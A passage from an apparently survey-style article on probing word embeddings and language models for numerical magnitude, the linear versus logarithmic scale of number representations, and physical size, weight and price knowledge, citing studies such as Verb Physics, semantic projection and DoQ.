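They also tried a version without a fixed range, as an addition to BERT's training. For two numbers $x$ and $y$ in a passage, an extra penalty pushes the cosine distance between their vectors (1 minus the cosine similarity) towards

$$\frac{2\,|x - y|}{|x| + |y|}$$

For 500 and 2,000, the target is 1.2. The formula works for numbers of any size, so in principle BERT could learn a pattern that continues beyond the training range. On reading questions with numerical answers, the penalty raised F1 from 90.28 to 91.40 at best. The evaluation didn't separate numbers in the training range from larger ones, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern continues.

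### Probes on current language models

Most recent probes have also been tested only on numbers within their training range. The probes of Kadlčík and colleagues, for example, choose among the numbers from 0 to 999, so they cannot output 1,847.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) covered a much wider range in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They trained linear probes on the internal vectors of language models with seven or eight billion parameters to predict the logarithms of numbers with two to nine digits. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3 percent on artificial questions and 19 percent on scientific papers. The training and test numbers in the artificial questions had the same range of lengths.

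Yuchi and colleagues' probes did much worse on a notation they had not been trained on. Half of the numbers in the questions were in ordinary notation, such as 580, and half in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both had an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. Yuchi and colleagues explain that many different sets of weights fit one notation, and training on that notation alone does not select a set that also works for the other. The same reasoning applies to a probe trained on numbers up to 500, since its training does not select weights that also work at 2,000.

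Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation directly in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave chat models lists of words, asked how many words each list contained, and trained a linear probe to predict the count from the vector at the point where the model begins its answer. The prompt contained no numeral for that count.

A probe trained on 320 lists of 3 to 10 words and tested on 200 lists of 11 to 15 words predicted an average of about 9.9 for every length. After rounding, it didn't get a single list right at any of the four layers reported. This resembles the plateau that Wallace and colleagues found with BERT, but this probe is linear, so its predictions would have kept rising if the vectors had kept moving in the direction that tracked the count from 3 to 10.

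When Ait Hou and colleagues trained the probe on every list length except one, it identified the missing length more than 70 percent of the time if that length was from 11 to 14. The models evidently represent counts above 10 in a way that a linear probe can read, but the probe needs training examples of both shorter and longer lists.

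## Is a number's size stored on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

On a linear scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their difference, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 110, while on a logarithmic scale it depends on their ratio, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. Many psychologists think people's sense of number is roughly logarithmic, with small numbers spread out and large ones squeezed together. Word vectors arranged this way would separate 2 from 5 far better than 902 from 905.

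The early studies chose a scale without testing it. Wallace and colleagues trained their probes to predict the number itself, so an error of 10 counted the same whether the number was 20 or 900. In work on scalar probing, the probes predicted an object's weight or price as an order of magnitude, which is a logarithmic target.

### What GloVe's error rules out

GloVe's published error allows a rough test. Suppose the vector for $n$ contained only $\ln n$. A linear probe could then do no better than multiply $\ln n$ by a weight and add a constant. Let $U$ be the number divided by the top of the range, so that $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dividing by a constant shifts the logarithm without changing any correlation. $U$ has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, while $\ln U$ has mean −1 and variance 1. Their covariance is

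$$\int_0^1 u \ln u \, du - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/12}} \approx 0.866, \qquad R^2 = r^2 = 0.75$$

On numbers from 0 to 999, a linear probe given only each number's logarithm would reach an R² of 0.75, which means a typical error of about 144. GloVe's error with linear regression was 23.27, an R² of about 0.99, so its vectors must hold more than a single logarithmic direction. This is a calculation from the published table, and Wallace and colleagues didn't compare the two scales. The calculation applies only to the linear probe, because their three-layer network could convert a logarithm approximately back into the number.

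It doesn't follow that GloVe's scale is linear. The regression has 300 coordinates to combine, and a few curved ones can add up to something nearly straight. If the vector also held powers of the logarithm, each extra power would halve the error:

| What the linear probe can combine | R² | Typical error, 0–999 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln n$ | 0.75 | 144 |
| $\ln n$ and its square | 0.94 | 72 |
| Powers up to the cube | 0.98 | 36 |
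| Powers up to the fourth | 0.996 | 18 |
| GloVe's 300 coordinates | 0.99 | 23 |

The table shows how easily a compressed scale can be mistaken for a linear one, though nothing suggests that GloVe stores powers of logarithms. A linear scale can also be mistaken for a logarithmic one, since a vector containing only $n$ would give an R² of 0.75 for $\ln n$. A vector with many coordinates could score close to 1 on both targets. A high score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence of how the numbers are spaced.

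### Ratios in word2vec vectors

An early study, *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (Rinaldi and Marelli, 2020), examined the spacing between number words. It used vectors for "two" to "twenty" from word2vec's continuous bag-of-words model, trained on 2.8 billion words of English. Weber's law is the finding that the smallest difference people can detect between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size. If number words follow it, the similarity of two numbers' vectors should depend more on their ratio than on their difference.

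Across the 171 pairs of words, the cosine distance between the vectors correlated with the plain difference between the numbers at 0.76. The variance of a vector's coordinates also rose with the number's size, with a correlation of 0.82. Rinaldi and Marelli used the distance and the two variances to predict the ratio of the numbers in each pair, and explained 80 percent of its variation. They found a similar dependence on ratio in eight other languages, including Esperanto. For the months of the year, which have an order but no sizes, the same method explained only 25 percent.

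This is weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale than it may seem. A ratio is easy to calculate from a difference and two sizes, so evenly spaced vectors would also pass the test if their variance grew with the number. Rinaldi and Marelli point out that psychologists have the same problem, because a linear scale whose noise grows with size predicts the same behaviour as a logarithmic scale with constant noise.

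Word frequency could also account for much of the apparent effect, since writers use small numbers more often than large ones. The frequencies of the two words alone explained 77 percent of the variation in the ratios. Adding the vector measures raised that to 85 percent, so the vectors contribute something.

### Probes that predict the logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, studied the question in the large language models Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Like Wallace and colleagues, they trained linear probes on frozen vectors and tested them on numbers within the training range. But their numbers had up to ten digits, and they took the vectors from every layer of the model as it processed a question such as "What is the sum of 123 and 456?"

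"Linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the probe, not the scale of the numbers. The probes predicted $\log_2 n$ in every experiment, because raw values of up to ten digits made the regression unstable. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which suggests that the models' vectors encode $\log_2 n$ almost linearly. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether $n$ itself would have fitted just as well.

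R² was high at every layer, but digit count could explain most of that. The data had equally many numbers of each length, from two to ten digits. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that used only the length would reach an R² of about 0.99, even though its predictions would typically be off by a factor of 1.8. In the first layer of the smaller Llama 2, the predictions did fall into flat bands, one for each length. In the middle layers, they followed the true values much more closely.

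Two other results are more informative than R². First, as a control, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe to predict a random number of the same length that wasn't in the question. This probe did consistently worse than the probes for the real numbers, so the vectors contain information about more than a number's length. Second, at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 percent of the true number.

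They also tested whether Mistral-7B uses this information. Shifting its internal vectors in six middle layers along the probe's direction for the answer made the answer larger in 73 percent of cases. However, although a probe can read a whole number's approximate size from the vectors at its digits, the addition seems to depend on the separate digits. When the researchers copied the vector at the second digit of 9999 from a run on 9999 + 1234 into a run on 5678 + 1234, the answer changed from 6,912 to 7,212, as if 5678 had become 5978.

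The probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on both notations in Mistral-7B also predicted $\log_2 n$. Length alone would give an R² of about 0.988 if their numbers were evenly spread, so the probe's R² of more than 0.998 shows that it uses more than length. Its median error was 2.3 percent, which is about 2 for the number 100 and 23,000 for a million.

Yuchi and colleagues warn that the error is this small only because the probe is overfitted to one prompt format, in which every question was worded "Which is larger, a or b?" A new probe reached an R² of only 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may store in different directions, so one weighted sum can't cover them all.

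Even in the artificial questions, comparing the predicted sizes of two numbers was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15 percent. A separate linear probe, trained to identify the larger number, was right 94 to 99 percent of the time across seven open models. The models themselves, when asked, chose correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. They averaged 94.8 percent after being trained to answer with an added reward for vectors from which a probe could read the comparison, against 91.6 percent after ordinary training. Rewarding vectors from which a probe could read $\log_2 n$ brought no improvement, perhaps because the models already encoded it so well.

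### Measuring the spacing directly

Choosing a target for a probe to predict means choosing a scale in advance. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, avoided this by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the numbers' values. They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number, then a new number and an equals sign. They took the new number's vector from that last equals sign.

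The spacing is measured by $\beta$, the factor by which the gap between one group and the next grows. The numbers in each group are ten times as large as those in the group before, so a linear scale has a $\beta$ of 10 and a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps are equal, has a $\beta$ of 1. Partial least squares (PLS) is included for comparison. Unlike PCA, it receives the numbers' values and looks for a direction that tracks them. The rank correlations in the table show how well the PCA direction keeps the numbers in order, with 1 as perfect. The last column is for random strings of letters with matching lengths.

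| Model | β, PCA | β, PLS | Rank correlation, numbers | Rank correlation, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

When the method doesn't receive the numbers' values, every model's scale is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. $\beta$ is higher in all six models when the method does receive them. The individual figures are rough, because the two methods often used different layers and Mistral's 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28. Still, the pattern fits the GloVe calculation, where a method given the raw values could also find a more linear direction in the same model.

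Length is a more serious problem here than in the work of Zhu and colleagues. Because the groups sit around powers of ten, each has on average about one more digit than the last, so a direction that recorded only length would have a $\beta$ of about 1 and look perfectly logarithmic. In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings, which have length but no value, line up almost as well as the numbers do, which shows that this can happen. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 they don't, which is better evidence that those models encode size. AlQuabeh and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, in every model, the main direction accounts for a larger share of the variation among numbers than among letter strings.

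Cacioli (2026) dealt with length more carefully in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. The main tests used chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and placed 26 values from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity." Cacioli averaged each number's vectors over the sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. Like the cosine tests of Naik and colleagues, this method needs no trained probe, but it compares the whole pattern of distances with each scale.

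The logarithmic scale fitted better in all 16 of the later layers in both models. In Llama's best layers, differences between logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in the distances, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 percent. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, though less closely than in Llama. Log size accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation that other factors didn't explain, and digit count for 8 to 15 percent. Llama has a single token for 25 of the 26 values, so token count can't be the source of its size information. Nouns with matching frequencies showed no comparable pattern, which makes frequency a less likely explanation than it was for word2vec.

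These results are the best evidence for a compressed scale, but they don't establish an exact logarithm because, as Cacioli acknowledges, any smooth compression would produce similar correlations. The choice of numbers may also have strengthened these results. Above 10, every value except 15 is a multiple of 10, so the test could hardly detect the patterns repeating every 2, 5 or 10 that other studies find in number vectors. Size probably stands out more among these 26 values than it would among all the integers up to 1,000.

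Zhu and colleagues used only logarithms as targets for their probes, so their results already agreed with a logarithmic scale. Cacioli mistakenly describes them as having found that linear targets fit best, and so overstates the conflict with the compressed spacing found by AlQuabeh and colleagues. Cacioli is right, though, that this spacing is compatible with the success of linear probes, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

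A clear scale in the vectors doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Mistral had the same logarithmic spacing as Llama, yet it did no better than chance when asked which of two numerals was larger, while Llama was almost always right. Shifting Llama's vectors along a direction for log size changed its answers slightly in an early layer and hardly at all in a later one, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic. Cacioli had only 26 values to estimate that direction in 4,096 dimensions, so the late-layer result may be due to a poor estimate.

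The spacing can also depend on the sentence. *The Representational Geometry of Number* examines the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT and in Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra training on mathematics. On a compressed scale, 8 and 9 should be more alike than 1 and 2. BERT's vectors showed this effect in every kind of sentence the study compared. Qwen2.5-Math's vectors showed it when the number completed a sentence about which number is greater than or comes after another, but not when the sentence was about which is smaller or comes before. The range is too short to identify the scale precisely, since a straight line through the logarithms of 1 to 9 explains 91 percent of their variation. But the difference between sentences suggests that a contextual model need not have one fixed scale for a number.

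## Do word vectors show which of two objects is larger or heavier?

The vector for "house" comes from the words that appear near "house", and those words seldom give its size. People rarely write that a house is bigger than a person, because every reader already knows it. Forbes and Choi (2017) point out in *Verb Physics* that this reporting bias makes everyday facts hard to learn from text. They argue that text still contains such facts indirectly, since "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. If word vectors capture these clues, a probe should be able to predict from the vectors for "house" and "person" which is bigger.

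### Two sets of comparisons

Most of the work on this question uses Verb Physics, a dataset that Forbes and Choi built. They started with 100 common action verbs and looked for nouns that occur unusually often with those verbs, as "person" and "basketball" might with "threw", which gave them 3,656 pairs of objects. Three crowd workers compared each pair on size, weight, speed, strength (how durable something is, so diamond is stronger than glass) and rigidness (glass is more rigid than wire). They could answer that the first object has more of the property, less, or about the same, or that no general relation holds. After dropping pairs with no majority answer or no general relation, Forbes and Choi had between 2,184 and 2,586 pairs for each property.

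Many of the remaining pairs make poor questions. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) checked a sample of 100 for *How Large Are Lions?* and agreed with only 57 of the published answers. The questions included whether a father is bigger than clothes and whether a friend is stronger than a bed. The team then trained new crowd workers to relabel 7,322 comparisons, and discarded 59.5 percent of the comparisons because the objects weren't comparable or the workers disagreed. On the rest, the new labels closely matched the old ones, so the main problem was the questions rather than careless labeling. Even a probe that ranked every object correctly by size and weight would probably score well below 100 percent on the original data.

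A smaller dataset has easier questions. For *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) asked people which of two objects is bigger, with pairs drawn from 41 physical objects. They dropped pairs that people called "not obvious", such as a bird and a microscope, which left about 350 comparisons. They then added every comparison that follows from the others (if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C), for a total of 486. Both steps favour pairs that differ a lot in size.

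Bagherinezhad and colleagues estimated sizes from the web without using word vectors. Their system combined measurements from web searches with the relative sizes of objects in photographs, and got 83.5 percent of the comparisons right. An older method that used only the searches got 63.4 percent. Search results can be misleading because, for example, searches for the size of a car tend to find toy cars.

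### Comparing two vectors

Forbes and Choi trained a system that modeled verbs and objects together, and it got 70 percent of the Verb Physics test pairs right. A simple linear classifier that received only the two objects' GloVe vectors got 66 percent, and always giving the most common answer got 51 percent. The GloVe vectors alone were therefore enough to get most of the system's improvement over the 51 percent baseline.

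The model in *Extracting Commonsense Properties from Embeddings with Limited Human Guidance* (Yang, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2018) does not use verbs. It combines the vectors of two objects and compares the result with the vectors of words for the two ends of a scale, such as "big" and "small". With vectors from an LSTM language model, it reached 76 percent accuracy.

Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, used a simpler probe. They joined the frozen vectors of the two words end to end, or subtracted one from the other, and passed the result to a linear probe or a small neural network, which chose between "greater", "less" and "about equal". Like the earlier studies, they trained on only 5 percent of the data, just over 100 pairs per property.

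With so few examples, it helps to build in a fact that the probe would otherwise have to learn: if a house is bigger than a person, a person is smaller than a house. The probe therefore processes each pair in both orders and combines the results, so that evidence for "person is less than house" also counts towards "house is greater than person". Yang and colleagues had used this reversal step only when testing, where it raised accuracy from 71 to 76 percent. Goel and colleagues used it in training as well. These are their results, in percent:

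| Property | No vectors | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 66 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Weight | 67 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Strength | 66 | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Rigidness | 60 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Speed | 59 | 72 | 76 | 71 |
| Overall | 64 | 77 | 78 | 75 |

The "no vectors" column shows a majority baseline based only on how often each word was the greater or the lesser one in training. The scores are from the development set, which researchers use to adjust their methods, so they may be slightly too high.

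The three models perform similarly, though GloVe does better than BERT. Goel and colleagues suggest that a contextual encoder has little advantage when it receives single words without a sentence. Splitting words into pieces, which may contribute to BERT's trouble with numerals, is less likely to explain its lower score here because BERT keeps common nouns whole.

A probe can reach 64 percent, the baseline's score, by remembering individual words. Elazar and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the development and test comparisons contained an object from the training set. Around 4 percent could also be deduced from training examples. For instance, if a person is heavier than a fox and a fox is heavier than a goose, then a person is heavier than a goose. When they made a new split without these overlaps, the accuracy of the best earlier model fell from 76 percent to 70 on the development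 set and 71 on the test set. Memorising objects evidently helped the model, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing, assuming the most common answer was still right about half the time.

For a third dataset, Elazar and colleagues paired objects within one category, such as two animals, and again kept training objects out of the test. The model from Yang and colleagues got only 57 percent right, where always giving the most common answer would get 50 percent. The same model had scored 87 percent on the relabelled Verb Physics pairs. Overlap with the training data can't explain most of that drop, since removing the overlap from Verb Physics lowered the score by only five or six points. A more likely reason is that things in the same category tend to be closer in size, weight and speed. Elazar and colleagues did only slightly better, at 62 percent, using measurements they had mined from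 web pages, so the comparisons may be hard to learn from text.

### Objects the probe has not seen

Goel and colleagues also tested a probe trained on the size comparisons in Verb Physics on the 486 comparisons of Bagherinezhad and colleagues, where only about a third of the words had appeared in training. The probe got 87.9 percent right with GloVe, 90.5 with ELMo and 89.3 with BERT, all better than the system that used photographs. It must have learned something about size that applies to new words.

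The scores are high partly because of the easy pairs, and the ranking of the three models means little. ELMo got about 13 more comparisons right than GloVe, but each object appears in about 24 comparisons, so one badly placed object could reverse ELMo's lead.

Goel and colleagues also trained probes on only one word of each pair, to see whether the full probe was relying on words that are nearly always the larger one. On the relative-size pairs, the one-word probes scored between 65 and 74 percent. The researchers take the drop from the full probe as a sign that it does more than memorise. But a one-word probe should do well if the vectors encode size. Suppose a probe knows that an object is larger than a fraction $p$ of all the others, and knows nothing about the second object. Its best strategy is to answer "bigger" when $p$ is above one half, and its average accuracy is

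$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\, 1-p)\, dp = \frac{3}{4}$$

Knowing only one object's exact rank would give 75 percent accuracy on random pairs, and somewhat more here because the set leaves out pairs of similar size. GloVe's one-word scores of 73 and 74 percent are close to that. Since most of the words were new, these scores look more like evidence of size information than of a flaw in the data.

### One score for each word

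A linear probe with the reversal step compares objects in a very simple way. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors of the two words. Leaving out constants, which cancel in the end, the probe computes $a \cdot x + b \cdot y$ as its evidence for "greater" and $c \cdot x + d \cdot y$ as its evidence for "less", where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are lists of weights. The reversal step adds the evidence for "less" with the words swapped to the evidence for "greater", and does the same for "less". The difference between the two totals is

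$$(a \cdot x + b \cdot y + c \cdot y + d \cdot x) - (c \cdot x + d \cdot y + a \cdot y + b \cdot x) = w \cdot x - w \cdot y$$

with $w = a - b - c + d$. Each word therefore has a single score, $w \cdot x$, and the probe favours the word with the higher one. All the objects fall into one order, and the probe can never hold that A is bigger than B, B bigger than C and C bigger than A.

A linear probe always produces a consistent order because of its algebra, although Goel and colleagues present this consistency as something the models learn. Even random vectors would produce a consistent order, but it would be useless. The linear probes' accuracy is more informative, because it came within about one percentage point of that of the neural networks, which could have learned exceptions to a single order. One scale per property seems to be enough to reach this accuracy.

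The order is only roughly right. One example for GloVe runs from smallest to largest: head, knee, meal, chair, back, place, street, world, gate, air, floor, room. The start is sensible, but "world" comes before "gate". Yang and colleagues derive similar scores from their model, and for five random objects the order from largest to smallest is restaurant, gully, lung, bow, scissors. A static embedding has only one vector for "bow", although an archer's bow is longer than a lung and a bow in a ribbon usually isn't.

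The probes did badly when two objects were about equal. On these pairs, a linear probe was right 33 percent of the time with GloVe, 18 percent with ELMo and 12 percent with BERT, compared with 77 to 81 percent on other pairs. Goel and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Only a tenth of the training pairs were labeled as about equal, and an ordering shows which object comes first but not whether two objects are close enough to count as equal.

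The second reason is incomplete, because the probe produces scores as well as an order, so it could output "about equal" whenever two scores are close. But it would have to learn how close they should be from about a dozen examples per property, and its scores would have to be precise enough for equal objects to land close together. People also disagree about the cut-off. When Yang and colleagues had two people label comparisons for their own dataset, 58 percent of the disagreements were about whether two things, such as a spider and an ant, counted as similar.

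The scores have no units, so they can rank a restaurant above a pair of scissors but can't give the length of either in metres. A probe that predicts actual sizes or weights can also be tested on Verb Physics.

### A scale made from six words

All these probes learned from labelled comparisons. Semantic projection, which Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, introduced in a preprint, needs none. It takes the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge" and the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny", subtracts each small word from each large word, and averages the nine differences:

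$$s = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(l_i - m_j\right) = \bar{l} - \bar{m}$$

Here $l_i$ are the vectors of the large words, $m_j$ those of the small words, and $\bar{l}$ and $\bar{m}$ their averages. The vector $s$ points from "small" towards "large". The score of an object with vector $x$ is the dot product $x \cdot s$, which measures how far along this direction the object lies. The same direction can rank animals, cities or mythological creatures.

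In a made-up example with two coordinates, the large words average (3, 2) and the small words average (1, 3), so subtracting the small average from the large one gives $s = (2, -1)$.

| Animal | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Tiger | (4, 5) | 3 |
| Horse | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Elephant | (5, 3) | 7 |

The horse's vector is closer to the elephant's than to the tiger's, perhaps because people ride both horses and elephants. But on the size line, the horse is next to the tiger. Projecting the vectors onto this line removes the other differences between the animals, much as regression on number vectors leaves out whether a number is round.

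The published version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), compares these scores with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or sports by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated up to 50 items on a sliding scale. With GloVe, the median correlation between the scores and the average ratings was 0.47, equivalent to explaining about 22 percent of the variation in the ratings. The projection put 65 percent of item pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

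The results varied widely. The correlation between the vectors' estimates and people's ratings was 0.94 for first names by gender and −0.15 for cities by cost. Estimates of size correlated with the ratings for animals and mythological creatures. Grand and colleagues also removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. Across the 32 combinations of category and property with statistically significant results, this lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, so the extreme items don't account for all of the agreement.

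Unlike a probe's accuracy, this method's results can't come from memorising objects in a training set or learning the task from labels, because the method uses neither. The researchers choose only the six words. That choice matters because the nine differences for a property point in noticeably different directions. The angle between one of them and the mean of the other eight averages about 57 degrees.

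The method needs words for both ends of the scale. Projecting onto only the large words or only the small words gave a median correlation of 0.06. Yang and colleagues had found something similar when they trained their model on four of the Verb Physics properties and tested it on the fifth, giving it only the words for the new scale. With both words, it got 74 percent right on size and 58 percent on speed. With one word, its accuracy on speed fell to 32 percent. The size result is less impressive than it seems, because the model had trained on weight, and larger things are usually heavier.

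ELMo did slightly better than GloVe with trained probes, but with projection it had the lowest median correlation, 0.26, compared with 0.33 for word2vec, 0.41 for fastText and 0.42 for BERT. A trained probe can find information in any direction, while projection finds it only along the line between the chosen adjectives. ELMo's vectors may well encode size in a different direction from the line between "small" and "large".

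The 65 percent figure also fits the poor results on pairs from a single category. Grand and colleagues compared animals only with animals and cities only with cities, so their test had few easy pairs such as a house and a spoon. Results from two different methods suggest that word vectors separate very different objects well and similar ones only a little better than chance, although the projection result covers many properties besides size.

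### Associations and inferences

If text seldom states that one thing is bigger than another, a model might have to infer it from what people do with things. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested a related kind of inference, though not about relative size. They asked whether an object has a property (does a boat require fuel?), whether an action suits an object (can you drive a boat?), and whether an action goes with a property (if you can drive something, does it require fuel?).

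The researchers trained small networks on GloVe and ELMo vectors, but they trained the whole BERT model, which helps it more than a probe would. The scores below are for BERT on objects in photographs, though its input was only words. F1 is reported here on a scale from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed matches.

| Task | F1 for BERT | F1 for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.67 | 0.61 |
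| Object and action | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and property | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Forbes and colleagues conclude that these models learn only associations that people have written down. Writers often mention driving a boat but have little reason to mention that driving it takes fuel.

The low score in the last row is weaker support for this than it appears, because the human expert, who labelled 50 examples, scored hardly any higher. Stronger support comes from a different average, which gives each action or property equal weight however often it occurs. By that measure, the expert scored 0.65 for actions and 0.67 for properties, while BERT scored 0.36 and 0.25.

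The success of the size probes is consistent with this conclusion. A linear probe needs only one score per word, and that score can come from the word's own associations. If "house" often appears near "enter" and "spacious", and "spoon" near "hold" and "tiny", their vectors can differ along a size direction even if no text compares the two objects.

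## Can a probe recover actual weights, lengths, prices and durations?

A probe that only compares objects gives each word a score without units. To predict weights in grams, a probe needs thousands of training examples labeled in grams. Weighing, measuring and pricing that many things would be a huge job, so Elazar and colleagues collected measurements already written on billions of English web pages. Later work used their collection, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), to train probes.

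### Measurements from the web

DoQ's software looks for numbers followed by a unit and converts them to standard units, so an acre-foot becomes 1,233.48 cubic metres. It skips numbers without a unit, as in "New York was a scorching 110". It then records the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same sentence or, in stricter versions, within ten or three words of the measurement. A sentence about an oak barrel with a capacity of 225 litres therefore adds that volume to the entry for "oak barrel". The entries cover ten dimensions: time of day, price, length, area, volume, mass, temperature, duration, speed and voltage.

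Each entry in DoQ is a distribution rather than a single value. This suits a word like "dog", which covers many breeds, or "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. DoQ has about 118 million entries for nouns, but only 266,655 of them are based on more than 1,000 measurements.

The method treats any measurement near a word as a measurement of the thing the word names. Elazar and colleagues drop sentences that contain a negation, but many errors remain. A sentence about annual production gives peanuts a mass of 828,000 tons, and one about a frozen surface gives "surface" a duration of 155 days. Alfalfa gets a mass in tons because people write about the harvest rather than the plant. Turkey ranks as the hottest country, with an average temperature of 58.8 °C, presumably because some of the temperatures come from recipes for turkey meat.

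To check the data, the team took the median for each of 1,271 entries and widened it to a range between powers of ten. For the speed of a car, a median of 99.7 km/h became 10 to 100 km/h. Raters in India accepted 69 percent of the ranges overall, with rates of 79 percent for length, 61 percent for mass and 58 percent for price. Raters in the United States accepted 76 percent of the price ranges, so part of the disagreement was about local prices, such as whether a suit can cost more than $1,000.

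The medians work better for ranking things. Comparing medians gave the right answer for 87.7 percent of the relative-size pairs that Bagherinezhad and colleagues collected.

DoQ's errors affect what a probe trained on it can show, because the probe learns to predict which measurements people write near a word, and these aren't always measurements of the thing the word names. An encoder trained on similar text could match DoQ on alfalfa because both reflect similar sentences about harvests.

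### Twelve orders of magnitude

*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) used DoQ to probe word2vec, ELMo and BERT for the masses, lengths and prices of things. The study kept only nouns with more than 100 measurements, which left 76,424 for mass and over 200,000 each for length and price.

The researchers took the base-10 logarithm of every measurement, in grams, metres or dollars, and rounded it to a whole number from −2 to 9, which gave twelve buckets, one for each order of magnitude. A 50-pound dog weighs about 22,700 grams, which has a logarithm of 4.36, so it goes into bucket 4. That bucket runs from about 3.2 to 32 kilograms and also contains many house cats. Even a probe that always chose the right bucket would only place a weight within a tenfold range.

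For ELMo and BERT, Zhang and colleagues put each noun into a short sentence, such as "The dog is heavy" for mass, "The dog is expensive" for price and "The dog is big" for length, and represented the whole sentence with a single vector. Other adjectives and sentence forms gave very similar results. For word2vec, they averaged the vectors of the words in the object's name. They kept all the vectors frozen and used only linear probes.

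One probe was a classifier, which gives each bucket $k$ a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k \cdot x + c_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} e^{a_j \cdot x + c_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $a_k$ is a list of weights for bucket $k$ and $c_k$ is a constant. Training pushes the twelve probabilities towards DoQ's distribution for the noun. The other probe, a regression, predicted only the logarithm of the median.

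A prediction counts as correct if it picks the bucket with the most measurements in DoQ. The baseline ignores the noun and always predicts the average distribution of the training data. These are the classifier's results, in percent:

| Quantity | Baseline | word2vec | ELMo | BERT | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 | 30 | 43 | 42 | 57.0 |
| Mass | 15 | 26 | 36 | 33 | 53.7 |
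| Price | 24 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 47.6 |

ELMo and BERT clearly beat the baseline on all three quantities, while word2vec barely beats it on price. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best encoders cover about half the distance from the baseline to the ceiling.

Scoring against this ceiling is generous, because a probe could exceed it. The ceiling was estimated by picking a bucket at random according to the noun's true distribution and checking whether it was the most common one. A probe that predicted the distribution correctly could always choose the most common bucket and score 100 percent. The ceiling therefore measures how concentrated the data are. On average, 53.7 percent of a noun's masses fall into its fullest bucket. Measured against 100 percent, ELMo covers about a quarter of the distance for length and mass and a sixth for price. Noise in DoQ probably puts 100 percent out of reach,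 so the fair figures lie between these and the ones based on the ceiling.

ELMo's accuracy on mass rose from 36 to 43 percent when the probe was restricted to animals, where "crane" can only mean the bird. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that context matters. But the baseline doubled from 15 to 30 percent, so ELMo's lead over it shrank from 21 points to 13. Animals vary less in weight than objects in general, which makes guessing easier. There were also only 519 animals, far fewer than in the full set of objects.

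The regression did much worse than the classifier. Its accuracy ranged from 12 to 24 percent for length, 20 to 22 percent for mass and 14 to 21 percent for price, and it beat the baseline only on mass. Zhang and colleagues infer that a probe needs the full distribution to extract sizes reliably.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In DoQ, the lengths for "runner" have two peaks, one for strips of cloth and one for race distances. Suppose 40 percent of the lengths were near 1 metre, 25 percent near 100 metres and 35 percent near 10 kilometres. The median would be near 100 metres, but a regression that predicted the median perfectly would get no credit, because the most common bucket is 1 metre.

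### Numbers in scientific notation

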